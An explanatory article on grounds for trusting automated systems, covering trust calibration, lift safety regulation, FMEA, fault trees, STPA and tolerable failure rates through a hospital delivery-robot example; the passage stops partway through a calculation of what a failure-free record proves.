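# How far to trust an automated system: failure modes, regulation, inspection and shutdown controls

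## What it means to trust an automated system, and on what grounds

An automated system is a machine or computer program that does part of a job without a person directing each step. Examples include lifts, autopilots, driverless taxis and AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools and accounts so that they can carry out tasks in many steps. Most people who depend on these systems cannot examine them. A lift passenger has to decide whether to get in without seeing the brake, and could not tell a worn brake from a sound one anyway.

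A decision to trust an automated system can rest on four grounds: knowledge of how the system fails, the rules its maker must follow, inspection, and some means of stopping it. Safety engineers have long used all four, usually together.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Here, trusting a system means relying on it to do a stated job under stated conditions when its failure would cause loss or harm. Trust comes in degrees. An office might let an AI agent draft payments but not send them, or let it send only payments below a certain sum.

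Psychologists often define trust as an attitude. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it, and uses "reliance" for the behaviour. The distinction is useful because an operator may think highly of an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Here, "trust" means the behaviour, because relying on a system is what exposes people to harm and what a hospital or an airline has to decide about.

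A system's trustworthiness is how much trust it deserves. This depends on what the system can do in the setting where it is used, regardless of how confident the user is. Lee and See graph the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the user's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal, and they call this calibrated trust. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust.

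Trust can be well calibrated on average and still be too coarse. Suppose a user relies about equally on a system that fails once in ten tasks and on one that fails once in a thousand. Lee and See call this poor resolution. They also ask how specific trust is to particular functions and particular moments. A driver might reasonably rely on a car's lane-keeping on a dry motorway but not in snow, so the question "Do you trust the car?" is badly formed unless it specifies the function and the conditions.

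### Relying too much and too little

The usual names for the two errors come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of research on how people use automation. Misuse is overreliance on automation. The term does not imply bad intent here, although discussions of AI often use it for deliberate wrongdoing. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped.

Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

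Disuse is often justified by the machine's performance, even when it looks like stubbornness. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause, and trace many of them to designers who ignored how rare the thing to be detected is. Suppose a dangerous fault is present on one day in 1,000, and an alarm sounds on every such day and also, by mistake, on 1% of ordinary days. Despite this low false-alarm rate, the alarm will sound about eleven times over 1,000 days, and about ten of those will be false. Staff who learn to ignore it are responding sensibly to what they have seen, but they will probably ignore the true alarm too.

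Parasuraman and Riley add a third term, abuse, for the error designers and managers make when they automate whatever they can without regard for how people will perform afterwards. The operator is left with the remaining tasks. Often this means watching a machine that hardly ever fails, which can lead to both misuse and disuse.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran a series of experiments to test how strongly people are drawn to rely too much on AI. In the third and most telling experiment, 420 psychology undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. An AI assistant then advised them on five of the questions. On the first four, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with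 the others. After each round, the researchers told half of the students the correct answer and gave the other half no feedback.

For the fifth question, the researchers picked the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and had the assistant argue for the wrong answer.

Among students who talked with the assistant and learned the correct answers along the way, 67% gave up their own correct answer if the assistant had been right four times before, compared with 21% if it had been wrong four times. Feedback therefore helped students decide when to rely on the assistant, but only partly. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance, so four fluently argued wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference to how far students relied on the fifth. The conversation itself accounted for much of the switching.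 When other students saw only a one-line hint with no argument, between 6% and 25% switched, depending on the group.

The experiment supports limited conclusions because the participants were students at one university with little at stake, and the researchers had instructed the model to persuade them and allowed it to say false things. It measures how far people can be led, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary assistant leads them that far.

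Expertise only partly protects people from an automated system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up credibility. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. The figures do not carry over to a working clinic, because the AI was simulated and erred far more often than a hospital would be likely to accept.

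### Failure modes, hazards and safe states

Deciding how much to trust a system requires a few terms from safety engineering. A failure mode is a particular way in which a part or function can stop doing what it should. Thomas (2017), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, gives the simple example of a valve, which may stick open or stick shut. These two failure modes may have completely different consequences. If the valve lets cooling water into a reactor vessel, sticking open wastes water, while sticking shut may cause an explosion.

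A hazard is a state of the system that, in bad enough circumstances, leads to harm. A landing door open on an empty lift shaft is a hazard even when nobody is in the building. Thomas uses the word more widely, for anything that may cause harm. Risk, by contrast, combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be.

A system that seldom fails can still be unsafe, and Thomas rightly insists on keeping safety and reliability apart. A car that often fails to start is unreliable but safe. More seriously, a system can do exactly what its designers specified and still kill people, because the designers missed something. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the system against its safety requirements. They report that the accidents came instead from requirements that did not deal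 with every hazard. They cite the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in a single sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air.

A system is in a safe state when it can be left alone without causing harm. A delivery van is in a safe state when it is parked with the brake on. An aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands, which is one reason nobody proposes an emergency stop button for aircraft.

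Last, the operating conditions are the places, times, speeds and tasks for which the makers intended the system and gathered their evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it makes no sense to discuss a mechanism's safety apart from its surroundings, since the harm happens in those surroundings. They point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software by itself. The same program therefore needs a new safety argument when used in a different aircraft.

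### The four grounds in a passenger lift

Most people step into a lift without thinking about whether it is safe, and they are generally right to, though few could say why. The law sets out many of the reasons. The European Union's *Directive 2014/33/EU* (2014) lists the essential safety requirements for new lifts, and nearly every one addresses a known way a lift can fail.

| What can go wrong | What a new lift must have |
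|---|---|
| A rope breaks | At least two independent ropes or chains, each with its own anchorage |
| The car falls or runs too fast | An overspeed governor, and a device against free fall that does not depend on the ropes |
| The car starts with a landing door open | Interlocks that prevent starting until all landing doors are shut and locked |
| The car travels past its lowest point | Buffers between the car and the bottom of the shaft |
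| Too many people get in | A control that prevents a normal start above the rated load |
| The power fails with people inside | Emergency lighting and a two-way link to a rescue service, both able to work without the normal supply |

Failure analysis gives grounds for trust because people have worked out in advance how the system could fail, and the design includes a response to each failure they identified. It does not cover failures that nobody thought of.

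Regulation makes someone answerable for the result. Under the directive, the manufacturer and the installer must assess their product to identify all its risks, then design for them. National authorities police the market. But these duties cover a lift only as installed. The European Commission explains that maintenance falls outside EU legislation and is left to each country. Passengers do not know any of these people and do not need to. Lee and See note that people trust engineers more because of the education and regulation behind the role than because of any individual's ability.

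A lift in perfect order when it leaves the factory can still wear out, so it needs inspections to check that it remains in good order. In Britain, regulations from 1998 require these inspections, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, explains the duty to lift owners in *Thorough examination and testing of lifts* (2008). A competent person must thoroughly examine a lift that carries people at work at least every six months, unless a scheme based on a rigorous risk assessment sets another interval. The examination includes the ropes, brakes, governor and door interlocks. HSE advises against giving the job to whoever does the routine maintenance, because that person would be checking their own work. If the examiner reports a serious defect, the owner is legally required to take the lift out of service at once. The lift must also be examined again after a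 substantial change to it, or after a major change in operating conditions that is likely to affect it.

Another ground for trust is a shutdown control, which is any means of stopping a system or taking away its power to act. If a lift car runs too fast, the governor trips and the safety gear grips the guide rails, whether or not anyone inside has noticed. This limits the harm whatever the cause of the excess speed, so it is the ground to fall back on when the others fail, for example because the analysis overlooked something or the examiner missed a frayed rope.

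However, this only works because a stopped lift can be made safe for the people inside, which takes more than a brake. The directive forbids a stop so abrupt that it injures them. A sudden stop can also hurt people on escalators. Where someone could fall into the shaft, the doors must stay locked if the car halts between floors. The car needs ventilation for a long wait, and rescuers need a way to get people out.

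The grounds for trust also depend on one another. Examiners know which parts to look at because someone has listed how lifts fail. The safety gear is worth having only if somebody checks it, and the owner pays for the check largely because the law requires it. Without the examinations, passengers would be relying on a second rope that nobody had checked since it was installed.

### Why a good record does not settle the matter

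An obvious shortcut is to trust a lift because it has run for ten years and nobody has been hurt, without considering anything else.

An elevator's service record is useful evidence, but only about the parts that its trips have tested. Ten years of ordinary trips have tested the motor and the doors many thousands of times. They may never have tested the safety gear, because the car never falls on an ordinary trip, so the record may provide no evidence about the part that matters most in an emergency.

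Showing that a system has a very low failure rate takes a very long record without failures. Thomas sets out three assumptions on which any inference from a failure-free record also depends: the future will resemble the period the record covers, every dangerous failure was noticed and recorded, and nothing in the system has changed. He calls these assumptions onerous and thinks most arguments for reusing software in safety-critical work fail all three. In his view, the earlier record counts for nothing after a software change unless someone can prove that the change could not affect the failure rate. This is hard to prove for any product that receives regular updates.

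The experiment by Jones and colleagues shows two of these assumptions failing. Students without feedback could not tell a record of four wrong answers from a record of four right ones. Students with feedback did have an accurate record. Those with the reliable assistant had seen it correct them twice when they were confidently wrong, so it was understandable that they listened a fifth time. But the assistant's assignment had changed, and nothing in the first four answers could have revealed that. A longer record would have misled them at least as much.

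Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust in a system. One is performance, meaning what the system has done so far, which is the information a record provides. The others are process, meaning how the system works, and purpose, meaning what its designers built it for and whether the present use falls within that. Lee and See observe that trust tends to be stable when it has several of these bases but can be fragile when it has only one.

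The lift is an old machine with a settled body of law behind it, which most automated systems lack, so we will work through the details using an invented example of a newer system. A hospital has 20 delivery robots, each working 10 hours a day all year, for a total of 73,000 robot-hours a year. The robots share corridors with patients and staff and have a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, about a brisk walking pace. The hospital wants at most one serious injury per million robot-hours, and it has to decide how far to trust the robots without being able to examine their software.

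## Listing the ways a system can fail

Someone has to list the ways the hospital's robots could fail and injure people before any injuries happen, and engineers have three common methods for this. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they take the parts one by one and work out what happens if each fails. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the failures that could cause it. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they look at the commands that pass between people, software and machinery, and work out when each command would be dangerous. The robots' maker would normally do this work, since it has the drawings and the code, but the hospital still has to read the result and decide how much of it to believe.

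### Working up from the parts

The US armed forces formalised failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949, according to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025). Spacecraft engineers, carmakers and hospitals later adopted it, and researchers have since adapted it to machine learning.

The team first breaks the system into parts and notes what each part is for. It then lists each part's failure modes and traces the effects of each one, first on the assembly that contains the part, then on larger assemblies, until the effect reaches a person or stops the job. The team also records likely causes and any existing checks.

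Then it gives each failure mode three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be. Occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection is how hard it would be to notice the failure in time, so a high detection score is bad. Traditionally the team multiplies the three to get a risk priority number and deals with the highest numbers first. For the hospital's robots, part of the table might look like this:

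| Part or function | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle sensor | Goes blind and reports a clear path | Robot hits a patient at up to 1.5 m/s | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Delivery | Robot takes linen to the wrong ward | Staff lose time fetching it | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |
| Brake | Wears, so the robot stops late | Robot bumps into someone while slowing | 6 | 3 | 4 | 72 |
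| Battery | Runs flat in a corridor | Robot blocks the way until someone moves it | 4 | 4 | 2 | 32 |

The table is useful even before anyone multiplies the scores. To fill in the first row, the team has to find out what the robot does when its sensor sends nothing. The software might treat the missing signal as a clear path or as a reason to stop, and the maker can change this behavior cheaply at the design stage.

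The scores hold only for stated operating conditions. A wrong delivery has a severity of 3 when the robot is carrying linen. If the hospital started using the same robot to send medicines, a wrong delivery could harm a patient, and the score would have to rise.

Most of the numbers in these analyses are educated guesses. More rigorous techniques exist, but Thomas observes that most of the analyses rely on intuition and judgement.

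### Why two scores of 90 are not equally bad

The blind sensor and the wrong delivery both score 90. If the hospital relied on these numbers, it would worry equally about a robot running into a patient and a load of sheets arriving on the wrong floor. The problem comes from multiplying the individual scores, which are reasonable enough on their own.

The scores are ranks, so they show only order. A severity of 6 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily twice as bad. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) examined FMEAs by two English hospital teams, whose occurrence scale had uneven steps. A score of 5 stood for one failure every six months, 8 for one a month, and 9 for one every three or four days. A failure scored 9 therefore happens about eight times as often as one scored 8, but the higher score raises the risk priority number by only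 an eighth.

Shebl and colleagues also describe several oddities that the engineer Bowles found in the arithmetic. Three ten-point scales give 1,000 combinations but only 120 different products, so 88% of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 never occur. The highest product is 1,000 and the next is 900. Many combinations share a product. For instance, 21 combinations give 90, with severities ranging from 1 to 10.

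The same small change in judgement can also affect two scores very differently. Failures scored 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8, where the first number is severity, both come to 192. If the team raises each severity by one point, the first score rises to 256 but the second only to 216, so the milder failure now ranks above the more severe one.

A risk priority number also has no units, so the hospital can't use a score of 90 to determine whether the robots meet its limit on serious injuries. It needs estimates of how often those injuries would occur.

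In 2019 the car industry bodies AIAG, from the United States, and VDA, from Germany, dropped the risk priority number from their joint handbook. Oancea, Ionescu and colleagues (2026) describe its replacement in *An Intelligent Framework for Implementing AIAG–VDA FMEA and Action Priority (AP) Assessment*. Assessors still give each failure the same three scores, but then look up the combination in a table that assigns a High, Medium or Low priority for action. The table can rank a severe, rare failure above a mild, frequent one even when multiplying their scores gives the same number.

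This is an improvement, but it fixes only the last step. A team that badly underestimates how often the sensor stops detecting anything will still look up the wrong entry.

### Working down from an accident

Another limit of FMEA, which better scoring would not fix, is that the team considers one failure at a time, while many accidents happen only when two or three failures occur together. Fault trees cover combinations of failures. Bell Laboratories developed them in the early 1960s to analyse the Minuteman missile for the US Air Force, according to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*.

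The analyst writes the accident or hazard at the top of the page and asks what events could directly cause it. The analyst joins these events with an OR gate if any one of them would be enough, or with an AND gate if they must all happen together. The analyst then repeats the process for each event until reaching basic events that need no further explanation.

Suppose the robots' maker responds to the first row of the FMEA by adding a second obstacle sensor. The event at the top of the tree is "the robot does not stop for a person in its path". Below it is an OR gate with three branches:

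- the brake fails
- the software ignores a correct warning from a sensor
- neither sensor detects the person, which requires the first sensor *and* the second to be blind

The last step is to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. Here there are three: both sensors going blind together, the brake failure alone, and the software error alone. With the second sensor added, one blind sensor can no longer cause a collision by itself, but a brake failure or software error still can. A maker can therefore truthfully advertise "dual redundant sensing" on a robot that one worn brake can make dangerous.

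Analysts can also put probabilities on a tree. They multiply the probabilities below an AND gate if the events are independent, and add the probabilities below an OR gate if they are small. If each sensor is blind for one hour in 1,000, independently of the other, both are blind at the same time for one hour in a million.

Such calculations usually go wrong by assuming that parts fail independently. If both sensors look out through the same plastic cover, and the cover is too dirty to see through for one hour in 10,000, the sensors will be blind together about a hundred times as often as first calculated. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause disables several parts that they had counted as independent. It appears in a fault tree only if the analyst has thought of it.

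*STPA Handbook* (Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, 2018) describes a real case involving an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries. The batteries' maker had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke from such an event, with valves that needed electrical power. The battery malfunction also shut down the unit that supplied that power, so the system was unavailable when it was needed.

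Fault trees and FMEA work well together because FMEA identifies basic events and fault trees show how they combine to cause a system failure. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found 11 studies that used fault trees, nine of which also used FMEA.

### Looking for dangerous commands

Both methods assume that something breaks. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has been developing System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) since 2004 to cover accidents that happen without any part breaking.

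Leveson and Thomas give many examples. The Mars Polar Lander had sensitive sensors in its legs so that its software could shut down the engines on landing. The sensors also normally produced false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In a less serious case, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as cars do on a ferry. The disabled cars brought the ferry system to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to pull them off.

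An STPA has four steps.

First, the analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, such as injury to a patient, and which hazards could lead to them. They describe each hazard without mentioning any part of the system. "Sensor failure" would be a poor description because it names one cause and draws attention away from the others. Leveson and Thomas recommend keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards.

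Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram showing which people and machines give commands to which others, and what information comes back. In the hospital, staff give jobs to a dispatch program, the program sends the robots on their routes, and the robots control their own wheels and send requests to automatic doors.

Third, the analysts look for situations in which each command would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four possibilities, which they say cover every case. The table shows all four for a robot's command to open a ward door.

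| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The robot waits at a closed door without opening it and blocks a bed coming up behind |
| It is wrong in the circumstances | The robot opens the door of a locked dementia ward while a patient is standing beside it |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The robot opens the door while it is still far down the corridor |
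| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The robot holds the door open while it stands still, or lets it close on a nurse who is following |

The circumstances matter in every row. Opening a door is harmless on most wards at most times, and nobody would have designed in a command that was always dangerous. Analysts keep a dangerous command on the list even when a safeguard exists, such as a nurse at a desk near the door, because the nurse may be busy and the maker would want to prevent the command anyway.

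Fourth, the analysts work out how each unsafe command could arise and how a safe command might fail to take effect. In this step they find hazards that occur even when no part is broken.

Suppose a robot arrives at the locked ward and the door opens as it should. A visitor steps into the robot's path. The sensor detects the visitor, the software orders a stop and the brake holds. The robot keeps the door open because it was designed to do so until it had passed through. A confused patient walks out past it and reaches the stairs.

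Every part worked as designed. The door's designers made it open for robots, and the robot's designers made it stop for visitors, but nobody had considered how long the door might stay open while the robot stood still. The FMEA table would probably not include this hazard, because each row starts with a failure in a part or function.

Once the analysts have seen the problem, they can write a new requirement, perhaps that a robot stuck in a doorway must alert staff within a few seconds. Or they could require it to reverse out so that the door can close. But reversing is a new command, and a robot could reverse into someone, so they would have to check that command against the same four possibilities.

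One drawback of STPA is the number of safety requirements it generates. An analysis of a complex operation such as helicopter flying can produce as many as a few thousand, and analysts lack a good framework for deciding which matter most, according to *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025). *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA of a radiotherapy system, dealt with the volume by picking out scenarios that interested the local department, mainly because they resembled recent experience or seemed to reveal a gap in existing precautions. It acknowledges that this selection was subjective and that another department could not reuse the resulting priorities.

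### How much the lists miss

A list of possible failures justifies trusting a system only if it includes most of the failures that matter. Researchers can test this by having two teams list the failures of the same system and comparing their lists, or by comparing one list with what later went wrong. Few have done so, and their results have raised doubts about how complete such lists are.

Shebl and colleagues studied two teams at large teaching hospitals in the same National Health Service trust. In 2009 each team carried out its own failure mode and effects analysis of prescribing, giving and monitoring the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams agreed on the main steps. Each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. They also scored the failures so differently that they would have tackled different ones first.

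Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by comparing two catches, and the same calculation gives a rough idea of how many failures both teams missed. If each team had drawn its 50 failures at random from one pool, an overlap of 17 would imply a pool of about 147 (50 × 50 ÷ 17). Together the teams found 83, which would leave about 64 that both missed. The estimate is rough because teams tend to think of the same obvious failures, which makes the pool look smaller than it is, and they may describe one failure in different words, which makes it look larger.

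The researchers also tested the lists more directly, against three years of the trust's incident reports, where they found 22 relevant incidents. Thirteen were of kinds that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem, which neither team had thought of. With so few incidents the proportions are uncertain, and staff do not report everything. But an omitted dose is a simple failure, and an STPA analyst, who has to ask of every action what happens if nobody takes it, would probably have found it.

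STPA's developers, Leveson and Thomas, write that in every comparison it found everything the older methods found and more, for much less time and money. Other researchers' results are more mixed.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each. The design was sensible because every group used all three methods, and together the groups applied each method to all three systems.

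| Method | Average share of the safety requirements found | Share of the types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements but took the longest, contrary to the handbook's claim about cost. It still produced slightly more requirements per minute than FMEA. The figures in the first column add up to 100%, so they seem to be each method's share of everything the students wrote down, and they do not show how complete each method's list was. The lists came from only nine group sessions, and the students had little experience of safety analysis.

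*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compares the two methods on a car's forward collision-avoidance system. One experienced analyst used STPA and found 22 hazards. Another, who had not seen the first analysis, used FMEA and found 21. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched something on the STPA list, and eight did not. The paper's table of matches leaves 11 STPA hazards unmatched, although its text gives nine. Neither list was complete, since each included hazards missing from the other.

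These differences may not be due to the methods alone, because each method had only one analyst and the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the person. The hospital teams used the same method and shared only 17 failures out of 50, a smaller overlap than Sulaman and colleagues found between two different methods. This comparison is loose because the systems and matching rules differed, but it suggests that the choice of analyst matters at least as much as the choice of method. STPA results also vary. When researchers had analysts repeat an STPA, the analysts' second attempts agreed only weakly to moderately with their first.

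Several authors recommend combining methods. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* describes a comparison for mobile robots by Bensaci and colleagues. They judged STPA superior to bowtie analysis, which uses a diagram to link the causes of an event to its consequences, but still advised using both.

Pooling the lists that different people make also seems to help. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon tested a related method and found that individuals did poorly, but their pooled lists did much better. Experts later judged that some entries the researchers had first counted as false alarms were possible risks.

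Before reading the maker's analysis, the hospital could ask a nurse, a porter and a maintenance engineer to list separately the ways the system could fail. This would cost little, and the overlap between the lists would help show how much was still missing. If the three wrote their lists together, the first person to speak would steer the others, and the overlap would reveal much less.

### Judging someone else's analysis

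The maker will probably hand over a finished document with many scores and few blank cells, but this shows very little about the quality of the analysis. Younus and colleagues report that companies often treat FMEA as a compliance exercise. SAE's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), the current industry standard, evidently addresses this problem, since it stresses that the result should be better designs and not completed forms.

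A reader without engineering training can first check whether the list is specific to this system in this place, or would read the same for robots in a warehouse. An analysis for a hospital should mention patients with walking frames, drip stands, wet floors and locked wards. If it mentions only motors, batteries and "obstacles", someone may have copied it from an earlier product. The reader can also check the date of the analysis against the software version, because SAE expects the analysis to change when the design does.

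Software can make it easier to copy old lists of failures. Oancea and colleagues built a system in which a language model helps to write FMEA reports for a laser-cutting process. To stop the model inventing things, they restricted it to failures and remedies that the company's experts had already recorded. This precaution is sensible, but it means the reports will not contain a failure the experts have never thought of.

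It is also a bad sign if the list leaves out what people do. Someone will overload a robot, prop open a door, silence an alarm or step backwards into a corridor while talking. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), an STPA of a breast-screening robot, names three possible causes of operators' mistakes: poor information from the machine, a wrong idea of how it behaves, and faulty instructions. The list also needs to cover patients and visitors. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* divides the task of getting dressed into stages and examines what the user might do at each stage that could cause a hazard.

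Even careful analysts can overlook human error. Sulaman and colleagues classified every hazard on their two lists, and none was a human error. They suggest that the collision-avoidance system involves little human input. But it works by warning a driver, who can override the automatic braking and so switch the system off for that emergency. An outside reader would have been right to ask what happens when a startled driver overrides the braking by accident.

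The most revealing check is whether the analysis changed anything. For each serious failure, the document should name an action, the person responsible and some evidence that the action worked. Falling scores are weak evidence. In the laser-cutting case, 4% of the failure modes were first rated High priority and 29% Medium. After the team made improvements and rescored everything, all were Low. The paper attributes this to real changes, including standard settings and better inspection. That may well be right, but the people who made the changes also gave the new scores. Defect counts from before and after would be more convincing.

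Likewise, if the occurrence score for the robots' sensors going blind has dropped from 4 to 2, the hospital should ask what the maker changed and how often sensors have gone blind since. A lower severity score deserves more suspicion, because rescoring a collision at 1.5 m/s in a meeting doesn't make it less harmful. Severity should fall only if something such as a lower speed or a softer front has reduced the harm.

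Finally, the hospital can repeat the test that the two antibiotic teams failed by asking other hospitals with the same robots for their incident reports and marking which incidents were in the maker's analysis. A few omissions are normal, but if the most common incident is missing, the hospital should not rely on the rest of the analysis until the maker has explained the omission.

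## Setting a tolerable failure rate and finding the evidence for it

Once the hospital has listed the ways a robot could hurt someone, it must decide how often it would accept such an injury and find evidence that the robots stay within that limit. Setting the limit requires a judgement about people, after which finding the evidence is mostly a matter of arithmetic. If the limit is strict, it would take far too long to show that the robots meet it just by running them and waiting to see how often they injure someone.

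### Choosing a limit

For a fleet of this size, the hospital's limit of one serious injury per million robot-hours allows 0.073 serious injuries a year, or about one every 14 years.

A limit like this depends on how severe the harm is, how many people are exposed to it, and whether it can be undone. The hospital might put up with a bruised shin every few months but not a broken hip. Exposure is easier to overlook when the limit is a rate per robot-hour. If the hospital bought 200 robots and kept the same rate, it should expect a serious injury about every 16 months. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale.

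They also distinguish recoverable losses from permanent ones, such as the release of secret information. An office can often get its money back if an AI agent pays the wrong supplier, but nobody can make patients' records private again once the agent has published them, so that mistake needs a much stricter limit.

None of this is enough to set a tolerable failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby call tolerability a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. In the hospital, patients would bear much of the risk of a collision, while much of the benefit would go to the hospital's budget, so there is good reason to ask patients before setting the limit.

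The best-known limits come from aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives approximate limits based on the severity of the failure. A failure that causes distress and possibly injuries should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a failure that seriously injures or kills a small number of people, and once in a billion hours for a catastrophic failure, which kills two or more people and usually destroys the aircraft.

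The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation by British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, so they allowed one per 10 million hours for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which left one per billion hours for each. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed under the whole approach have proved acceptably safe in service.

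Besides setting a numerical limit, the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. It also does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show why such a tiny figure is reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a failure with that rate has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once. An aircraft has many critical systems, so allowing each a much higher failure rate would soon lead to crashes.

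Factories and chemical plants often use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), which apply to a particular safety function rather than a whole product. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the failure limits for functions that operate only on demand, and a chart from the instrument maker PR electronics gives the hourly limits.

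| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The middle column is for functions that have to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The last column is for those that act more often or all the time.

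### "Safer than a human"

When a machine takes over a person's job, the obvious limit on its failure rate is the person's own failure rate. In 2017, a German government ethics commission applied this standard to automated vehicles, saying that regulators should license them only if they were expected to cause less harm than human driving.

The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen think this standard is necessary but far from sufficient. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) begins with the difficulty of a fair comparison. A new automated car on quiet city streets in good weather will look safe compared with the average driver, whose record includes driving in snow, driving drunk and driving a 12-year-old car. The type of road alone can change the result a great deal. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times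 as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

Better safety equipment can also make it hard to see that an automated driver is worse than a human one. Suppose a carmaker adds automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes, and an automated driver, which causes some. The car may still be safer than the average car on the road, although it would be safer still with the braking and a human driver. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

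Their most serious objection is that reducing total deaths can move risk onto other people. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but the additional pedestrians killed never chose to ride in it. They add that courts do not excuse a driver for running a red light and killing someone just because the driver has saved lives elsewhere, and see no reason to excuse a computer.

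The best reply is that delay also leads to deaths. In 2017, Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, compared introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. They found that introducing the cars early prevented more harm.

This is a strong answer to anyone who demands perfection, but Koopman and Widen don't demand it. It is weaker against the objection about moving risk, because early cars kill different people from the ones they save. It also assumes that someone knows the cars are already slightly safer, which is very hard to establish for deaths in the first years. A sensible compromise is to treat human drivers' safety record as the minimum standard and check each affected group separately.

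The hospital should compare the robots with porters pushing trolleys. If the robots take over only daytime linen rounds, it should not compare their record with that of porters who also move beds at night. If the robots reduce back injuries among porters but knock over patients, a lower injury total would not be enough to show that their failure rate is tolerable.

### How much a clean record proves

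Suppose the robots have run for *n* hours without seriously injuring anyone. The true injury rate could still be above zero, since the hospital may have been lucky, but a short calculation shows how high it could plausibly be.

If injuries happen independently at a steady rate of *r* per hour, the chance of having none in *n* hours is e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

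e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

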